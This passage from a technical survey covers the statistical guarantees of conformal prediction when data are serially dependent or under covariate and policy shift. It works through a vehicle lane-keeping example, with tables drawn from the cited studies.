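The bound on the coverage gap does not shrink as α does. At a 90% target, an engineer can cancel a gap of 0.012 by calibrating at 91.2%. At a 99.9% target, the same gap is twelve times the permitted miss rate, and a useful guarantee would need a gap of perhaps 0.0001. Barber and Pananjady's bound reaches that level at about 195,000 transitions for a = 0.5 and about 1.3 million for a = 0.9.

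The engineer can do much better by throwing most of the data away. Zheng and Proutiere analyse a version of split conformal prediction that calibrates on every K-th point only. If the model comes from separate data and the calibration run is stationary, blocking bounds the gap by

2 · (n/K) · β(K),

which falls geometrically as K grows. The price is a small calibration set, which may give more coverage than intended and whose threshold depends more on luck. To balance the gap against this overcoverage, they let K grow like t_mix · ln n, and the gap is then of order t_mix/(n ln n). An engineer who worries only about undercoverage can space the points more widely. For a = 0.9 and a gap of 0.0001, the formulas give the following:

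| Points kept | Spacing | Transitions needed | Highest target with a finite threshold | Standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 115 | 1,035 | 90% | 9 points |
| 99 | 138 | 13,700 | 99% | 3 points |
| 999 | 160 | 160,000 | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| All | 1 | 1.28 million | over 99.99% | under 0.1 points |

For a 99.9% target, thinning reduces the data requirement about eightfold. But it requires the engineer to know roughly how fast the system's dependence on its past decays, whereas ordinary split conformal prediction can be run without knowing β(τ).

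The advantage is less clear when training and calibration data come from a single run. Zheng and Proutiere's bound then has an extra term (1 + αr)/(n + 1) + β(r), where r is the number of points separating the two data sets in the proof. If the engineer actually discards r points between them, the extra term should reduce to β(r).

Their simulations used a lazy random walk on a ring of 20 positions and a linear system with a = 0.9. Coverage approached the target as n grew, both with and without thinning. Thinning gave higher coverage, which was clearly above the target when few points remained. A small correction to the quantile level removed most of this excess. Each setting had 1,000 trials, so the coverage estimates have a standard error of about 1 percentage point, which is too large to detect differences of the size in the table. All versions came close to the target on a month of euro–krona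 exchange rates and a year of French electricity prices.

### Runs that have not settled, or never settle

A real run starts from a particular state, such as the vehicle in the centre of its lane, so it is not stationary at first. Lee and Matni require only that the system converge to a stationary distribution. Their mixing coefficient compares the stationary distribution with the distribution of the data point k steps ahead, given the past.

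They study risk-controlling prediction sets, a close relative of split conformal prediction that uses the smallest radius whose miss rate on the calibration data is at most α. The guarantee is training-conditional. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of runs, the miss rate on a fresh draw from the stationary distribution is at most α plus a gap. If blocking divides T transitions into s interleaved groups of m points, the gap is

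√( log( s / (δ − Tβ(s)) ) / m ).

With T = 1,000, β(τ) = 0.5^τ and δ = 0.1, the best spacing is about 15 and the gap is about 0.28. If the test point comes k steps after the end of the run instead of being a fresh draw, the gap increases by at most β(k).

Blocking does not help when the system never settles. With k = 0, the vehicle follows a random walk, x′ = x + w. Its variance grows by 1 at every step, and no fixed gap is long enough to make past and future nearly independent at all times. Here Lee and Matni use decoupling, which imagines a second copy of the data point at each time step, drawn from the same conditional distribution given the real past. Given the real run, the copies are independent, so concentration inequalities apply to them without any mixing.

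The resulting theorem is about coverage given the history. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of runs, the probability that the next outcome is a miss, given everything that has happened so far, is at most

α + √(8 log(1/δ) / T) + η.

The middle term is about 0.14 for T = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. The discrepancy η is the probability of a miss at the next step minus the average miss probability over the calibration run, where each calibration step's probability is conditional on the steps before it.

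Most of the difficulty comes from η. If the logging run ends at x = 3, where the radius of 1.90 misses 34% of the time instead of the average 10%, η is about 0.24. The theorem is correct, but its bound includes this whole loss. The engineer also can't calculate η directly from the data. The estimator that Lee and Matni cite needs limits on how far the system strays from stationarity, and possibly several runs. They also allow unequal weights on the calibration points, which can reduce η but makes the middle term larger. They report no experiments.

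If the error distribution drifts slowly, one remedy is to calibrate only on recent errors. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (Halkiewicz, 2026) shows that when drift is roughly steady over a history of length T, the best window contains about T^(2/3) errors and gives a coverage error of order T^(−1/3). On 99 real series, recent windows scored better than the full history in 86% of comparisons, using a score that penalises both width and misses.

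### Can an engineer check that a system mixes?

The mixing bounds are only as reliable as the value of β(τ) used in them. This coefficient depends on every possible event in the past and future, so no single finite run can establish it. For example, most runs of Barber and Pananjady's worst-case series consist entirely of independent scores, and an engineer who saw one of these would wrongly conclude that β(τ) is zero.

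The rate of forgetting can be estimated if the chain has enough structure. For finite-state chains that look statistically the same when run backwards, Zheng and Proutiere use an existing estimator of this rate and show that its error has little effect on coverage. But the estimator's accuracy depends on the probability of the rarest state, so the run has to visit even that state often. For continuous data, they fit a straight line to the logarithms of the autocorrelations, which gave a rate of 0.57 per step for the exchange rate data and 0.78 for the electricity prices.

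Autocorrelations can be badly misleading about mixing, as an example in Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, demonstrates:

x′ = (x + c)/2, where c is 0 or 1 by the flip of a fair coin.

The influence of the old state halves at each step, as it does for the vehicle when k = 0.5, and only the noise differs. In the long run, x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and its autocorrelation halves at each step, so the straight-line method would give a rate of 0.5.

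In binary, each step moves all the digits of x one place to the right and puts the new coin flip in front. The state therefore contains every earlier flip, and its exact value determines the whole past. The scores have the same property. If the model always predicts 1/2, the score is V = |x − 1/2|, and the previous score was |2V − 1/2|. The future determines the past across any gap, so β(τ) does not tend to zero.

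A stable linear system can thus fail to mix if its noise is discrete, which Lee and Matni rule out by assuming normal noise. The failure disappears if a sensor records only the first ten binary digits of x, because each reading then depends only on the last ten flips, and readings ten or more steps apart are exactly independent. Whether the mixing bounds apply can therefore depend on digits that no instrument could measure. This seems to be a weakness of β(τ) as a measure of dependence rather than a sign that split conformal prediction fails on this system.

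Zhai and colleagues replace mixing by functional dependence. Run the system twice with the same noise, except that the second run has a fresh draw at one step. Then find the probability that, k steps later, the two scores lie on different sides of a threshold. Let θ_k be the square root of this probability for the worst threshold, and Θ the sum of θ_k over all k. For continuous scores and large enough n,

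|coverage − (1 − α)| ≤ 2/n + 3(Θ²/(4n))^(1/3).

In the coin-flip system, changing a flip from k steps ago moves the state by at most 2^(−k−1), and Θ is at most about 4.4. The bound holds but is weak. At a 90% target, it applies only with at least about 39,000 calibration points, and a million points reduce the gap only to about 0.05. A second bound, of order 1/√n, requires the next score to have a bounded density given the past. The coin-flip system does not meet this condition because its next state can take only two values.

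In simulations of a closely related system that also fails to mix, the actual loss of coverage was small. Nominal 90% sets covered 89.6% of outcomes with 16 calibration points, 88.8% with 32, and 90.2% with 4,096. Rounding raises coverage in small samples, so a fairer comparison is with exchangeable data, which would give 94.1% coverage with 16 calibration points and 90.9% with 32. Compared with those figures, the loss was 4.5 percentage points with 16 calibration points and 2.1 with 32. It roughly halved as the calibration set doubled in size, much as it would for a mixing process, and had disappeared by 256 calibration points.

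Another approach is to remove the dependence before calibrating. Dai, Wu and Politis (2026) do this in *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* by replacing each outcome with its estimated percentile given the preceding states, which makes the data nearly independent. They bound the coverage error under β-mixing and prove that coverage is correct in the limit for some processes that may not mix. The method depends on a good estimate of the whole transition distribution, which ordinary split conformal prediction does not need.

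### When is a shortfall in a test run surprising?

When errors are correlated, misses cluster, so the fraction of outcomes covered in a test run varies more than it would with independent data. Oliveira and colleagues' bound on this fraction is too loose for judging an ordinary shortfall in coverage.

Zhai and colleagues derive its approximate distribution. Calibrate on n points and test on the next m. If the functional dependence is summable and the score density is well behaved near the threshold, the covered fraction is approximately normal for large n and m, with mean 1 − α and standard error

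σ · √(1/n + 1/m).

Here σ² is the sum, over all time lags, of the covariance between hits at two steps separated by that lag. For independent data, σ² = α(1 − α).

Suppose the vehicle has 1,000 calibration steps followed by 1,000 test steps, and the nominal 90% sets cover only 85% of the test outcomes. With independent errors, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points. Under the logging policy it is about 1.6 points, so the shortfall is about 3.1 standard errors and something has probably changed. If the gentler policy produced both the calibration and test data, the standard error is about 2.9 points, and a shortfall this large happens by chance about 4% of the time.

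In practice σ is unknown. Zhai and colleagues estimate it by cutting the calibration run into blocks and measuring how much the hit rate varies between them. They tested this on two standard models of volatile financial series, with about 524,000 calibration points and as many test points. A 5% test that ignored the dependence raised false alarms in 16% of runs on one model and 32% on the other, while the block method raised them in 5.5% and 5.6%. With only 512 points, the block method needed a small-sample correction to bring its false-alarm rate close to 5%.

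The normal approximation can break down when a process has long memory, meaning its autocorrelations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. A stable linear system with a finite-dimensional state and independent noise never has long memory, but the disturbances acting on a real system might. Researchers use long-memory models for geophysical and financial data. Zhai and colleagues analyse errors that are weighted sums of past normal noise, where the weight on noise from j steps ago falls like j^(−s), with s between 1/2 and 1. The usual approximation still holds for s above 3/4. For s below 3/4, the covered fraction fluctuates on the larger scale n^(1−2s), and its distribution is not normal even in the limit.

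At s = 0.6, fluctuations in coverage scale as n^(−0.2), so a thousandfold increase in data reduces them only about fourfold. With over a million calibration points and as many test points, the coverage of nominal 90% sets still ranged from 84.3% to 94.0% across the middle 95% of simulated runs. A conventional test that allows for autocorrelation but assumes normality raised false alarms in 44% of runs at a nominal 5% level. A method that repeats calibration and testing on shorter windows of past data reduced this to 5.7%. On hourly forecasts of New England electricity demand, where coverage was 91.2%, a test that assumes exchangeability rejected the 90% target, but the window method did not.

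## Reweighting calibration data when the shift is known

The bounds for mixing processes do not apply when the test inputs follow a different distribution from the calibration inputs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows that weighting the calibration scores removes the resulting coverage gap if the engineer knows how the two distributions differ. This method, weighted conformal prediction, keeps the exact marginal coverage guarantee for any model and any amount of data.

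### The weighted quantile

The method assumes covariate shift, with n independent calibration points and a test point that is independent of them. The density ratio w(x) is the probability density of the input x under the target distribution divided by its density under the calibration distribution. (The noise in the vehicle's equation is also written w. The density ratio always appears with its argument.)

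Only the threshold changes from ordinary split conformal prediction. For a test input x, the i-th calibration score gets the weight

w(Xᵢ) / ( w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x) ).

These weights add up to less than 1, and the remainder, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to an added score of infinity. The threshold is the smallest q for which the scores up to q have a total weight of at least 1 − α. With equal weights, this is the usual ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score. Multiplying w by a constant doesn't change the weights, so the engineer needs to know the ratio only up to a constant factor.

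The infinite score stands in for the test point's own score, which is not yet known. Without it, the coverage guarantee fails. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example with 10 equally weighted calibration points and a 90% target. If the infinite score were left out, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score and coverage would be only 9/11, or about 82%.

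Suppose the vehicle keeps its logging policy (k = 0.5) but now takes over from a human driver at intervals, and that handovers tend to happen further from the centre of the lane than the logged states. The engineer wants to predict the first step after a handover and knows the density ratio up to a constant:

| Distance from centre | Relative weight | Share of logged states | Share of handovers | Coverage of the radius 1.90 |
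|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 | 1 | 61% | 39% | 93% |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 30% | 38% | 88% |
| 2 to 3 | 4 | 7% | 19% | 76% |
| over 3 | 8 | 0.9% | 4.7% | 59% |

The old radius of 1.90 covers 86% of outcomes after a handover. With a large calibration set, weighting raises the radius to about 2.1, which covers 90%. The guarantee is still only marginal, and for handovers more than 3 units out, the new radius covers about 66% of outcomes.

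### Five points by hand

Suppose the engineer has only five calibration points. A 90% target would then give an infinite threshold even without weights, so take a target of 60%. Sorted by score, the points are:

| Score | State | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.3 | −0.7 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.7 | 2.3 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.2 | −1.6 | 2 | 10 |

If the test state is 0.5, its weight is 1 and the total weight is 11. The running total has to reach 60% of 11, or 6.6, which happens at a score of 1.7, so the threshold is 1.7. If the test state is 2.5, its weight is 4 and the total weight is 14. The running total then has to reach 8.4, which raises the threshold to 2.2.

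At a test state of 3.5, with weight 8, the running total would have to reach 60% of 18, or 10.8. The weights of the five calibration points add up to only 10, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible next state. This happens whenever the test point's share of the total weight exceeds α. At a 90% target, a finite set at 3.5 requires calibration weights that add up to at least 72, which takes about 45 logged transitions on average, compared with 9 in the unweighted method.

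The threshold now depends on the test input, so a planner has to recompute it for every state it considers. Pournaderi's analysis suggests that, with a large calibration set, the planner can avoid this by dropping the infinite score, which gives one threshold for all inputs. If w(X) has finite variance, the resulting change in coverage shrinks faster than 1/√n.

### Why coverage holds

The proof for exchangeable data relied on the test point being equally likely to have any rank. Here the chances are unequal but known.

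1. Write down all n + 1 data points as an unordered list z₁, …, zₙ₊₁, forgetting which one is the test point.
2. Let p be the density of a calibration point. The test point has density w(x)·p(x, y), because only the distribution of inputs has changed. If zᵢ is the test point, the density of the whole data set is w(xᵢ) · p(z₁) ⋯ p(zₙ₊₁). The product of the p's is the same for every i. Given the list, the test point is therefore zᵢ with probability w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)).
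3. The test score is thus a random draw from the listed scores with these probabilities. By the definition of a quantile, it is at most their weighted (1 − α)-quantile with probability at least 1 − α.
4. Replace the test score by infinity. If it was at or below the quantile, this can only raise the quantile, so the set still covers the outcome. If it was above, moving it further up leaves the quantile where it was, and the set still misses.
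5. Coverage is at least 1 − α for every list, and hence on average.

Step 2 would work for any data whose joint density has the form

w₁(z₁) ⋯ wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) · g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁),

where reordering the points leaves g unchanged. Tibshirani and colleagues call such data weighted exchangeable. Covariate shift is the case in which the first n weight functions equal 1. Unlike the ordinary method, the weighted one has no general upper limit on coverage close to the target, since a single point may carry a large part of the weight.

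*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) treats this argument as one case of a general scheme, in which a conformal method reveals part of the information about the data and posits a distribution for the rest. Ordinary conformal prediction reveals the unordered list and posits that all orderings are equally likely. The weighted method reveals the same list but makes the probability of an ordering proportional to w at its last point. Coverage is at least 1 − α if the posited distribution is right, and otherwise the loss of coverage is at most a total variation distance between the true distribution and one built from the posited probabilities. Methods that favour recent or nearby data also fit this scheme.

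Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that the weights can in principle come from any joint density, including that of a single correlated run. They point out that the general version requires the full density and a sum over all orderings of the data. Ten points already have 3.6 million orderings. An engineer who knew the density of an entire run would also have little need for conformal prediction, because prediction intervals could be computed from that density directly.

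### The airfoil experiment and effective sample size

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise, with five input variables such as frequency and angle of attack. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter with a target coverage of 90%, and tested on the remaining half. To create a shift, they resampled the test half with probabilities proportional to an exponential function of two of the inputs, so they knew the density ratio exactly.

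| Method | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | no shift | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true ratio | shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, estimated ratio | shifted | 91.0% |

Weighting restored the average, but coverage varied more from split to split than it had without a shift. A few heavily weighted points largely determine the threshold, so it depends more on luck. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

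( w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) )² / ( w(X₁)² + … + w(Xₙ)² ).

The effective sample size equals n when all weights are equal. For the five points above it is 100/26, or about 3.8. To check that the smaller effective sample size explained the extra spread in coverage, Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method on unshifted data, with the number of calibration points set to the effective sample size of their weighted data. The two histograms of coverage matched very closely.

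For large n, the effective sample size approaches n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the variance of w(X) over the calibration distribution, with w scaled to average 1. In the handover example, 1 + χ² is about 1.43, so 1,000 logged transitions give an effective sample size of about 700.

That figure is too optimistic for the vehicle. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, derives the variance of coverage across large calibration sets:

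( α²(1 + χ²) + (1 − 2α) · M ) / n,

where M is the average, over the target distribution, of w(x) for the points that the set misses and zero for the others. If misses are unrelated to the weights, this agrees with the effective sample size. But the vehicle's misses are most common far from the centre, where the weights are largest. The formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 transitions, as though there were only 480 unweighted ones. I would be surprised if learned dynamics models did not often behave like this, since both large errors and large weights occur where logged data are scarce.

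The largest weight can overstate the loss of accuracy from reweighting. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the target population, so its members have a weight of about 21. A bound based on the largest weight treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller than it is, even though χ² is only 0.2. Some loss is still unavoidable, because for any rule that picks a single threshold, there are score distributions on which coverage misses its target by an amount of order √((1 + χ²)α(1 − α)/n).

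### What the premises require

Step 2 of the proof multiplies the densities of the calibration points as if they were independent, which is wrong for consecutive transitions from one run. Thinning the run makes the error small here too, provided the test point is independent of the run.

The test point must also be independent of the calibration data. This assumption fails when an engineer uses the calibration set to decide where the system goes next. Prinster and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift and derive weights that account for how each choice of input depended on earlier data. Computing these weights requires knowing the selection rule, which is realistic when the engineer's own software makes the selection.

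**Support.** The calibration distribution must be able to produce every input that the target distribution can. If 5% of handovers happened in states that the logging policy could never reach, no weights could represent them. Correct weights for the other 95% would guarantee only 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%, coverage overall.

The calibration and target distributions can also overlap too little for reweighting to work well. Pournaderi proves that the coverage error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n exactly when χ² is finite. For two normal distributions with the same mean, this requires the target variance to be less than twice the calibration variance. The logged states have variance 4/3, so the limit is 8/3, but the states under the gentler policy (k = 0.1) have variance 5.26. Even with the exact ratio of state densities, the error would then shrink only about as fast as n^(−1/4), so halving it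 would take 16 times as much data. The marginal guarantee still holds, but any one calibration set may give a poor threshold.

Reweighting assumes that the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same after the shift. The worn steering motor violates this assumption, and so can a variable that nobody recorded. If drivers hand over mainly in high wind, the gusts after a handover are stronger than those in the log, and weighting by position cannot correct for that. Recording the wind and including it in the input could correct for it, if the log contains enough windy days.

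### Estimating the density ratio

The method also assumes that the engineer knows w. Usually the engineer has to estimate it from the calibration inputs and a sample of target inputs, whose outcomes are not needed. A common method is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If the classifier gives an input x the probability p̂(x) of being a target input, the odds p̂(x)/(1 − p̂(x)) estimate w(x) up to a constant factor.

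In the airfoil experiment, logistic regression and random forests both gave 91.0% coverage. The conditions were favourable, because there were five input variables and the true ratio had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The random forests sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which gives an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues clipped the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

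Knowing the cause of a shift can make the density ratio much easier to estimate. Suppose a robot predicts from camera images and only the lighting has changed, while the distribution of images under any given lighting is the same as before. The density ratio then depends only on the lighting, so the engineer does not have to compare distributions of images.

The cost of a wrong ratio has a simple bound, which Barber and Tibshirani credit to Lei and Candès. Let ŵ be the estimate, scaled to average 1 over the calibration distribution. Used as weights, ŵ gives exact coverage for a slightly wrong target distribution, the one whose density ratio really is ŵ. Moving to the true target distribution changes the probability of any event by at most their total variation distance. Therefore

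coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ · E| ŵ(X) − w(X) |,

with the average taken over calibration inputs.

Suppose the engineer has seen few logged states beyond 3 units and gives them a weight of 4 instead of 8. The bound allows coverage to fall by 2.3 percentage points, but it actually falls by about 0.6 points, because the misweighted states are only somewhat more prone to misses than the rest. Pournaderi tightens the bound by counting errors in the weights only to the extent that they are related to the scores.

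The engineer cannot calculate the loss from either version, since both involve the true ratio. Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, prove that any method with a finite-sample guarantee must return sets of infinite size with high probability unless the shift or the distribution of outcomes given inputs is fully known in advance. Practical remedies therefore add assumptions or offer a guarantee only in large samples.

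### Making estimated weights safer

Yang and colleagues combine the estimated ratio with an estimated model of the outcomes. To find the coverage of a given radius, one can average the model's predicted coverage over the target inputs, then correct it by the weighted average of the model's mistakes on the calibration data. If the model is right, the mistakes average to zero whatever the weights. If the weights are right, the correction removes the model's bias. The remaining error is

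E[ (ŵ(X) − w(X)) · (F(X) − F̂(X)) ],

where F(x) is the true probability that the radius covers the outcome at x and F̂(x) is the model's estimate. Statisticians call such a method doubly robust. With typical errors of 0.2 in the ratio and 0.05 in the model, the product is at most about 0.01. Coverage is correct in large samples if either estimate is good enough, but two bad estimates can still give bad coverage.

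Another option is to cap the weights. According to *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026), ordinary estimators overestimate the ratio in regions with many target points and few or no calibration points. The paper's method fits a ratio that cannot exceed a chosen cap and raises the coverage target slightly to compensate. Capping the vehicle's weights at 4 deliberately introduces the same error the engineer made by mistake. This lowers coverage by at most 2.3 points, so a target of 92.3% guarantees 90% coverage.

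*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) aims for a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets. The method keeps each calibration point with probability w(x)/b, where b is the largest possible weight. The kept points are independent draws from the target distribution, so a standard binomial bound applies to them. If the engineer has only an interval for each weight, the method assumes the worst-case weights within those intervals.

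This method discards most of the data, keeping about 199 of the 1,000 logged transitions in the handover example. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the prediction set may miss at most 12 of those 199. Pournaderi's alternative keeps all the points and takes the weighted quantile at a higher level, 94.6% in this example. The two margins are similar, but the first method involves random choices, so two engineers with the same data can get different sets.

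On nine shifts between image collections, Park and colleagues' method kept the error rate below its 10% limit, while unweighted sets and weighted conformal prediction did not. The comparison is slightly unfair to the weighted method, which guarantees only average coverage. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) extends the sampling idea with a correction for the estimated ratio, and its guarantee holds in large samples.

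### Matching averages and leaving points out

The density ratio is hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) avoids estimating it directly. It uses kernel mean matching, which looks for bounded weights that make the averages of a large family of smooth functions over the calibration inputs match their averages over the target inputs. The paper's bound on the coverage error has one term that grows with the remaining mismatch and another proportional to 1/√(effective sample size). The bound shows what good weights should achieve but is too loose to certify coverage. With an effective sample size of 700 and a perfect match, it still allows an error of about 24 percentage points at 95% confidence.

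A selective version also drops target points that the calibration data represent poorly and makes no coverage claim about them. Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested both versions on five collections of drug-like molecules, using the 15% most unusual molecules as the test set. The table gives the average distance between actual and target coverage, in percentage points, for targets from 50% to 90%.

| Data set | No weights | Logistic classifier | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
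|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Estimated weights can make coverage worse. On the HIV data, weights from the logistic classifier left coverage further from its target than using no weights. Kernel mean matching improved on the unweighted method everywhere, but on BBB-Martins even the selective version missed the target coverage by 21 points.

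Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that the selective version reduces the average error by 55% compared with an earlier method based on density estimates. Without selection, the reduction is about 19%, so most of the gain came from setting aside half of the test molecules, presumably the hardest half. A chemist can test those in the laboratory instead, but a vehicle 4 units from the centre of its lane still has to steer. A controller that relies on selective prediction sets therefore needs a fallback for the states they leave out.

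## When the shift comes from a new policy

A new policy changes which states and actions occur but not what follows each of them, so weighted conformal prediction can in principle correct for the shift. The engineer still has to supply the density ratio, which is harder for two policies than for two groups of handovers because the ratio depends on the dynamics the engineer is trying to learn. For many pairs of policies, the ratio does not exist.

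### When a policy change is a covariate shift

Write d(x) for a policy's occupancy, π(u | x) for the probability density of action u in state x, and p(x′ | x, u) for the transition law. A recorded transition then has the density

d(x) · π(u | x) · p(x′ | x, u).

Changing the policy replaces the first two factors and leaves the third alone. Mittal and Gupta study this situation for learned models that stay fixed while the policy changes. With L for the logging policy and T for the target policy, the transition law cancels and the density ratio is

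w(x, u) = d_T(x) / d_L(x) · π_T(u | x) / π_L(u | x).

The formula requires the transition law to be the same under both policies. The logging policy must also be able to produce every state and action that the target policy does. When both policies start from the same known population of states and the engineer predicts only the first step, the occupancies are equal and the formula reduces to the action ratio.

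The model's input has to include the action. If it includes only the current state, a new policy changes the distribution of outcomes for a given input. At x = 2, for example, the next state centres on 1 under k = 0.5 and on 1.4 under k = 0.3. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) covers this case for one-step decisions, such as which item to recommend to a user. Weights can still correct the shift, but they depend on the outcome as well as the input. The threshold therefore differs between candidate outcomes, and the engineer has to check a grid of them for every input.

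The log must also contain everything the logging policy reacted to. If a human driver steered against gusts that no sensor measured, strong corrections in the log coincide with strong gusts, and a controller that makes the same correction in calm air will reach a different next state. This is called unmeasured confounding. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, points out that with such confounding, even infinite data may not reveal the effect of an action. If the logging policy was software with known inputs, the engineer can rule out this problem.

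### One transition or the whole run

For a run of many steps there is a second ratio, which compares the probabilities of the whole sequence of states and actions. The transition law cancels at every step. If both policies start from the same distribution, what remains is the product of the action ratios,

π_T(u₁ | x₁) / π_L(u₁ | x₁) · π_T(u₂ | x₂) / π_L(u₂ | x₂) ⋯

An engineer who knows both policies can compute this product exactly without knowing the dynamics. But its variance reduces the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of runs divided by the second moment of the weights (the average of their squares). If each step multiplies the second moment by 1.1, a horizon of 100 steps multiplies it by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. A log of 14,000 runs would then have an effective sample size of about one run of the target policy.

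The coverage of a one-step prediction set depends only on how often the system visits each state and action, so the set needs only the occupancy ratio d_T(x)/d_L(x), not the whole-run ratio. The occupancy ratio averages over all the ways the system could have reached x, and it does not grow with the horizon as the whole-run ratio does. But it depends on the dynamics, so the two policies alone don't determine it.

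The classifier usually used to estimate the weights needs target inputs but no target outcomes, which helps very little in a dynamical system. To collect states from the target occupancy, the engineer has to run the target policy, and each new state is also the outcome of the previous step. The engineer can then calibrate on those data directly.

Simulating the target policy in the learned model does not solve the problem, because the model's error also distorts the simulated states. The vehicle's model predicts 0.5x + u, so under k = 0.3 it predicts a next state of 0.2x. With noise matched to the logged errors, which have variance 4/3, the simulated states settle at a variance of 1.39, while the real ones settle at 1.96. The resulting weights are close to 1 and raise the radius only from 1.90 to 1.91, but 90% coverage requires a radius of 2.01.

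Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, who evaluate policies from logged data, estimate the occupancy ratio from logged transitions and the target policy's action probabilities. van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work with a discounted occupancy, in which each later step counts less by a factor λ. It satisfies

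occupancy = (1 − λ) · starting distribution + λ · occupancy after one more step.

As λ approaches 1, this becomes the reasoning that gave V = (1−k)²V + 1 for the vehicle. The estimators search for weights under which the logged transitions satisfy the equation. Van der Laan and Kallus explain that this is difficult because the data contain no observed values of the ratio to fit, and there is no standard held-out test for choosing between two estimates. Estimates are also unstable where the ratio is largest, because the log has few points there. Van der Laan and Kallus's method rescales an existing estimate while keeping its ranking of states and actions. Its guarantees are about the accuracy of the weights, so an engineer would still have to convert that accuracy into a coverage gap.

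### A gentler policy, worked through

For the vehicle, weighting by the ratio of state densities is enough. The model predicts the effect of the action correctly, so its error, 0.5x + w, does not depend on the action, and the distribution of scores at a given x is the same under every policy.

The occupancies of the logging and target policies are both normal with mean 0. If r is the logged variance divided by the target variance, the second moment of the weights is r/√(2r − 1), and the effective share of the sample is its reciprocal, √(2r − 1)/r. The logging policy has k = 0.5 and an occupancy variance of 1.33.

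| Target policy | Variance of the state | Coverage of the old radius, 1.90 | Radius needed for 90% | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.4 | 1.56 | 89% | 1.94 | 99% |
| k = 0.3 | 1.96 | 88% | 2.01 | 88% |
| k = 0.25 | 2.29 | 87% | 2.06 | 70% |
| k = 0.22 | 2.55 | 86% | 2.11 | 40% |
| k = 0.1 | 5.26 | 79% | 2.50 | tends to 0 |

At k = 0.3, the 88% again somewhat overstates the threshold's reliability. Pournaderi's variance formula implies that the threshold is about as reliable as one computed from 62% of the sample.

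The second moment of the importance weights becomes infinite once the target variance reaches twice the logged variance, at k ≈ 0.21. The vehicle's behaviour does not change abruptly there, and coverage of the old radius falls smoothly from 86% to 79% as k decreases further. Reweighting therefore has too little effective data well before the shift looks large.

The marginal guarantee still holds. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that the proof needs no limit on the size of the weights. But the prediction sets can become useless. Suppose k = 0.1 and the weights of 1,000 logged transitions add up to about 1,000, their expected total. When the test point is more than about 4.4 units from the centre, it carries over 10% of the weight, and the prediction set contains every possible next state. The gentle policy spends about 6% of its time that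 far from the centre. Those steps count as covered, although the sets give a planner no information.

These weights are also correct only once the vehicle has settled under the new policy. At the switch, its states still follow the old occupancy. With k = 0.3, the variance is 1.65 one step later and 1.94 after five steps.

### Deterministic policies

Both steering rules are deterministic, which would normally make reweighting impossible. The logged state-action pairs all lie on the line u = −0.5x, while the target policy's pairs all lie on u = −0.3x, and these lines cross only at x = 0. The log therefore contains almost no pair that the target policy will produce, so no state-action ratio exists. The same is true of any two deterministic policies that choose different actions in the states the target policy visits.

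Another model, also wrong, predicts −0.5x − u. On the log, where u = −0.5x, it predicts zero in every state, as the original model does, so it has the same calibration scores and the same weighted radius of 2.01 for k = 0.3. But under the target policy its error is 1.5x + 2u + w, or 0.9x + w, and the radius covers only about 79% of outcomes, compared with 90% for the original model. No analysis of the logged scores can distinguish the two models. The state ratio worked only because the original model happened to be right about the effect of steering, which an engineer would not normally know.

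A logging policy that adds random noise to its actions avoids the problem, but the noise may need to be large. Suppose both policies add normal noise with standard deviation s. The state-action ratio for k = 0.3 then exists for any s above zero, but its second moment is finite only when s exceeds about 0.65. With s = 1, which makes the random steering as strong as the wind, the effective sample size is 56% of the actual size, and the noise doubles the variance of the vehicle's position. In the same setting, the whole-run ratio, which is the product of the action ratios, has an infinite second moment after only five steps.

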